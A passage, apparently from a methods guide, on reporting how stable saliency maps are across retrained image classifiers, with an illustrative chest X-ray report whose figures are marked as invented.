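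- Any groups of maps, with the share of networks in each and whether the groups reappear in newly trained networks.
- Maps from a second saliency method with a different design, because even the ranking of networks by stability can change with the method, as it did for chest X-rays.
- The effect of altering the highlighted region on each network's output, compared with altering an equally large region elsewhere. The alteration should look realistic, and trying several kinds helps to show that the result does not depend on one of them.

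For claims about a disease, the report also needs results on images from another source.

A short report on a chest X-ray might read (figures invented): "We trained 30 networks from the same pretrained weights, varying the data order and dropout. Grad-CAM maps for 'pneumonia' had an average correlation of 0.80 between networks, compared with 0.45 for maps of different patients. The maps highlighted the lower left lung in 24 networks and a text marker in the other six. Occlusion split the networks into the same two groups. Replacing the marker with background lowered the probability of pneumonia by 0.30 in those six networks and by 0.02 in the others. We have not tested images from another hospital."
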